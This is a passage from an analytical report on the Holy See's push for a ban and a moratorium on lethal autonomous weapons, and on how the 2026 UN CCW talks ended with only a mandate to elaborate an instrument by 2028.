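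The December 2025 text gives examples of what this phrase involves but does not define it. Somebody within a responsible chain of command should assess legal obligations, with due regard for ethics. Commanders should limit the targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. Without human intervention, the system should not be able to change its mission significantly, for instance by learning during the operation. People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should have a way to destroy or disable itself.

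These examples go some way towards the clarity Balestrero wanted, but they do not tell an officer when the control becomes too loose.

The Holy See's position also differs from the rolling text on what control is for. In the rolling text, human judgement and control are meant to ensure that LAWS comply with international law, so a very reliable machine might need little of either. In May 2026 Pope Leo wrote that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted by Human Rights Watch. "Self-aware" presumably means that the person understands what she is deciding. The Holy See took up this idea in the 2026 paper and added that specific people must answer for the decisions, according to PCh24.pl. A reliable machine would not remove that requirement, because the Holy See wants a person to make the moral judgement.

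Some governments read the official wording narrowly. Turkey said in September 2026 that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. If a treaty left these terms undefined, Turkey and the Holy See could both sign it while interpreting them differently.

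### An international organisation for AI

The Holy See has also revived its 2021 proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence. Monsignor Putzer first presented this as a way for all states to share the technology for peaceful purposes. InfoVaticana describes the 2026 version as a body to supervise the development of autonomous weapons.

One agency can serve both purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. A similar bargain might attract poorer countries that want AI and have no plans for autonomous weapons, and it could provide the verification that Balestrero's requests lack. But nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium, whereas software is easy to copy and hide, and much of the AI in a weapon may come from civilian products. Inspectors would need access to code and tests that armies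 consider secret, and the proposal is not detailed enough to show whether they would get it.

Balestrero did not mention the organisation in his August 2024 speech. His two requests do not depend on it, since states could adopt a treaty first and decide later how to check compliance.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also said LAWS could bring large advantages under IHL, presumably through greater precision.

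Supporters of a treaty agree that IHL applies, but the ICRC says that existing law, while it restricts autonomous weapons, "does not provide all the answers". New rules would clarify what developers may build, spare them costly redesigns and give countries common standards. Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine IHL. In response to arguments about precision, the ICRC says that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians.

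The argument about clarity is persuasive, since even the GGE's chair was unsure how much human involvement IHL requires. It supports common rules on testing, time limits and control. It gives less support to the Holy See's proposed ban on targeting people, because IHL is fairly clear that armies may attack enemy soldiers. To win that ban, Balestrero and his colleagues have to persuade governments that some lawful attacks are still wrong when a machine selects the victim.

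### Would a moratorium bind only those who keep it?

A government that stopped developing LAWS could be at a disadvantage against a rival that continued, perhaps in secret. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a drone has the forbidden software, so even a government that wanted a moratorium might hesitate to trust one.

The Holy See wants all countries to stop together. Its New York mission addressed its 2024 appeal to "all States", and InfoVaticana reports that the Holy See insists disarming a technology does not mean opposing progress. A joint halt would be fairer than a unilateral one, but states could still cheat.

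The ICRC thinks states can ban autonomous weapons before their use becomes widespread, and cites the CCW's fourth protocol, which did this for blinding laser weapons. It also cites the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that bans can work.

The laser ban is encouraging, but armies gave up little by accepting it because they had other ways to fight. Autonomous weapons are more tempting. In den Bosch said that many states, "if not all", are deeply interested in some of the capabilities that AI and LAWS promise. The landmine and cluster munition treaties are also mixed evidence, because Russia, China and the United States never joined either.

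A better argument for restraint may be that these weapons will spread. The ICRC expects armed groups and criminal organisations to use them too, so a government that develops a cheap drone to hunt its enemies may later have to protect its own soldiers and officials from copies. This gives even a powerful state a selfish reason to want limits, though it is a stronger reason to join a treaty that others will also keep than to stop first and hope they follow.

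## What did the Holy See say about the 2026 deadline, and what happened?

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, and it delivered its report on time. Separately, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted states to finish a treaty that year, but no treaty exists.

### The expert group's deadline and the Secretary-General's

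At their annual meeting in 2023, the CCW's parties told the GGE to "consider and formulate", by consensus, the elements of an instrument, such as a description of the weapons or a list of prohibitions. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something milder, so the group could complete its task without bringing a treaty much closer. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the task to delegations in August 2026 as "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

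Guterres set a more ambitious goal in 2023, when he called on states to agree by 2026 on a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems that function without human control or oversight. He could not make them negotiate, so the deadline was a political target with no legal force.

ABC News describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which would have been much easier to meet than a deadline for finishing them. But the Holy See's New York mission quotes him as wanting negotiations "to conclude" by then, and the same ABC News report says he hoped for a binding deal in 2026. States missed the deadline under either interpretation, since they had not agreed to negotiate by the end of November.

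### What Balestrero said about timing

In his August 2024 speech to the GGE, Balestrero called a binding instrument a matter of "utmost urgency" and asked for the moratorium to start immediately, but he did not name a year for the treaty. Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) reproduces his closing words, which help explain his urgency. He said that humanity will benefit from technological progress only to the degree that responsibility and values develop along with it. If weapons improve every year while the rules do not, the gap between them grows as talks continue.

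No text of a later GGE speech by Balestrero has surfaced, perhaps partly because of how in den Bosch ran the meetings. At the last session he held no general exchange of views, the part of a conference in which ambassadors usually read prepared statements, and he said he had handled earlier sessions the same way. He wanted comments on particular paragraphs instead. He also told delegations that the UN would post their statements only if they sent them to the convention's secretariat.

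### The New York mission and Monsignor Pacho

The Holy See's New York mission, rather than Balestrero, backed the 2026 deadline. Its 2023 *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* supported Guterres's call and urged all states to refrain from developing autonomous weapons in the interim. The Holy See repeated both points in a 2024 speech, adding that these weapons "violate public conscience". On 22 May 2025, it said that it "strongly supports" the proposal for a treaty by 2026.

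In 2023 and 2024 the mission backed a ban on LAWS "that function without human control or oversight", but in May 2025 it left out the qualification and spoke of prohibiting LAWS by 2026. This was probably shorthand, as the speech was mostly about protecting civilians. The mission backed Guterres's call again in October 2025, when at most 14 months remained before the deadline.

Monsignor Daniel Pacho, a Secretariat of State official, focused on the moratorium when he spoke at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026. In the extracts published by Crux, he said it "should be established immediately". He argued that once autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear, and states then go to war more readily.

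By that point, a moratorium was arguably a more realistic request than a treaty, because governments can announce one in an afternoon, while a treaty takes months to draft even when everyone wants it. But the Conference on Disarmament had no say over the GGE's mandate.

### The expert group finishes its work

In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 39 CCW parties that the chair's rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Holy See did not join the statement, and its reasons are unclear. It wanted a treaty urgently, so joining would have made sense, but it may have been reluctant to endorse a text that contained no blanket ban on weapons that target people.

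The group met again from 2 to 6 March 2026. In den Bosch circulated a summary in April and a revised rolling text on 5 June, then consulted the parties informally on 19 and 22 June. On 7 July he made the text the main part of a draft final report. He sent out further suggestions on 11 August and held three more rounds of consultations that month, so delegations had gone over the disputed paragraphs several times before the last session opened on 31 August.

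He told them they had the room for 30 more hours. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, warned in a video message that time for effective international action was running out.

At the opening, Russia said it would accept the rules for the meeting only as long as non-governmental organisations did not "politicise" the work or accuse states of anything. It added that the arrangement applied only to this session and set no precedent, which left it free to reopen the matter at the Review Conference.

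By 2 September the talks were very detailed. According to the transcript of that afternoon's meeting, United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico asked for tests in realistic simulations, arguing that real combat is unpredictable. The chair, short of time, asked the delegations still waiting to consider whether they needed to speak.

The GGE adopted its final report on 3 September, a day before the session was due to end, according to InfoVaticana. It met its deadline, though Løvold calls the result heavily watered down.

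The Holy See was more positive. In its November working paper, it took the report as a starting point and said it was time to turn the accumulated knowledge into a concrete framework. This was a sensible way to use a disappointing document, because every party had accepted the report, including the opponents of a treaty, and none could easily dismiss it.

### Who wanted a treaty, and who did not

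On 22 October 2026, 50 states called for a strict mandate to negotiate. They included Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The Irish-led group wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting, so even the governments pressing for the fastest progress were no longer aiming to meet the 2026 deadline.

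Pope Leo XIV also urged a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) at the end of October, ahead of the Geneva talks, Constantin reported. The conference could not have adopted a ban in a week, and could realistically at most have started negotiating one.

About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The opponents did not all give the same reasons:

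- **The United States** largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL, Bot Mutiny reports. The Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons.
- **Russia** had already argued in September that existing law was enough.
- **Israel** also opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, but its reasoning is less well documented.

ABC News attributes a simpler motive to Russia and the United States, that both want more freedom to develop the weapons. Haski (2026), in *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l’umanità*, finds the opposition of all three unsurprising because they are fighting wars in which their forces already use AI. He suspects that China dislikes restrictions just as much but was content to let Russia and the United States block them. Haski is a columnist and offers no evidence about China's intentions, though a consensus rule does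 make it easy for a reluctant government to stay quiet while a more outspoken one objects.

Guterres, the New York mission and the pope could all add to the already large majority in favour of a treaty, but the Holy See needed to change the minds of a few governments with strong military reasons to refuse.

### Five days that became six

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda. Its reservation of 31 August had concerned the same issue.

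Haski reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 300 organisations, complained that the conference had excluded people who oppose automated killing. The Holy See had a seat regardless of this dispute because it is a party to the convention.

A proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 then won the backing of a clear majority, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline instead. Løvold records how the proposal shrank over the following days:

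| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
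| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Thursday's alternative, "consider and formulate", repeated the wording of the GGE's 2023 mandate, so it would have sent states back to what they had been doing for three years. By Friday night, states were no longer promising a treaty, because an instrument with binding and non-binding elements might be mostly non-binding.

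Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd, because the convention's full title refers to "prohibitions or restrictions" on the use of certain weapons. Delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. If that was true, no argument made in the room by Balestrero's mission or anyone else could have succeeded.

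The Holy See's working paper is dated Thursday. In it, according to Payne, the Holy See called for political will "before it is too late" and said that serving peace means actively promoting international agreements. Delegations often share a paper before it appears as an official document, so others may have seen this one earlier. If they first saw it on Thursday, most of the bargaining by then was about whether to negotiate at all, and a detailed request to prohibit weapons that target people would have had little chance of changing the text.

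On Friday, the last scheduled day, the talks went into overtime and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, as The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports. The negotiators gave up on a treaty mandate just before 5am on Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

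### What states agreed

The parties will spend two more years on the subject and try to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the resulting rules could be legally binding or optional.

The table compares this mandate with the Holy See's requests. Most come from the November working paper, and the date comes from the New York mission.

| What the Holy See asked for | What states agreed in November 2026 |
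|---|---|
| A legally binding instrument | "An instrument", with its legal status undecided |
| A ban on LAWS that target people | No reference to prohibitions |
| A ban on LAWS that can be expected to cause accidental human casualties | No reference to prohibitions |
| Regulation of other LAWS | No reference to restrictions |
| A moratorium on development and use in the meantime | None reported |
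| An international organisation for AI | None reported |
| A treaty by 2026 | Work on an instrument until 2028 |

The Holy See got none of these things, although the mandate does not rule all of them out. States may still write prohibitions into the instrument and make it binding if every party agrees, but Russia and the United States can refuse in 2028, as they did in 2026.

Opinions of the outcome varied. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement", but admitted that it could be seen positively or negatively. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

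Nakamitsu's view has some merit. In 2023 the parties asked for the elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted the convention in 2024. But the General Assembly specified a convention from the start and the committee could settle disagreements by a vote, whereas the CCW's new mandate neither specifies a convention nor allows votes.

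Fihn's complaint is more convincing about the moratorium, because Balestrero wanted the moratorium to cover a wait that has now grown by at least two years. During those years governments may keep developing LAWS and using them wherever existing law allows.
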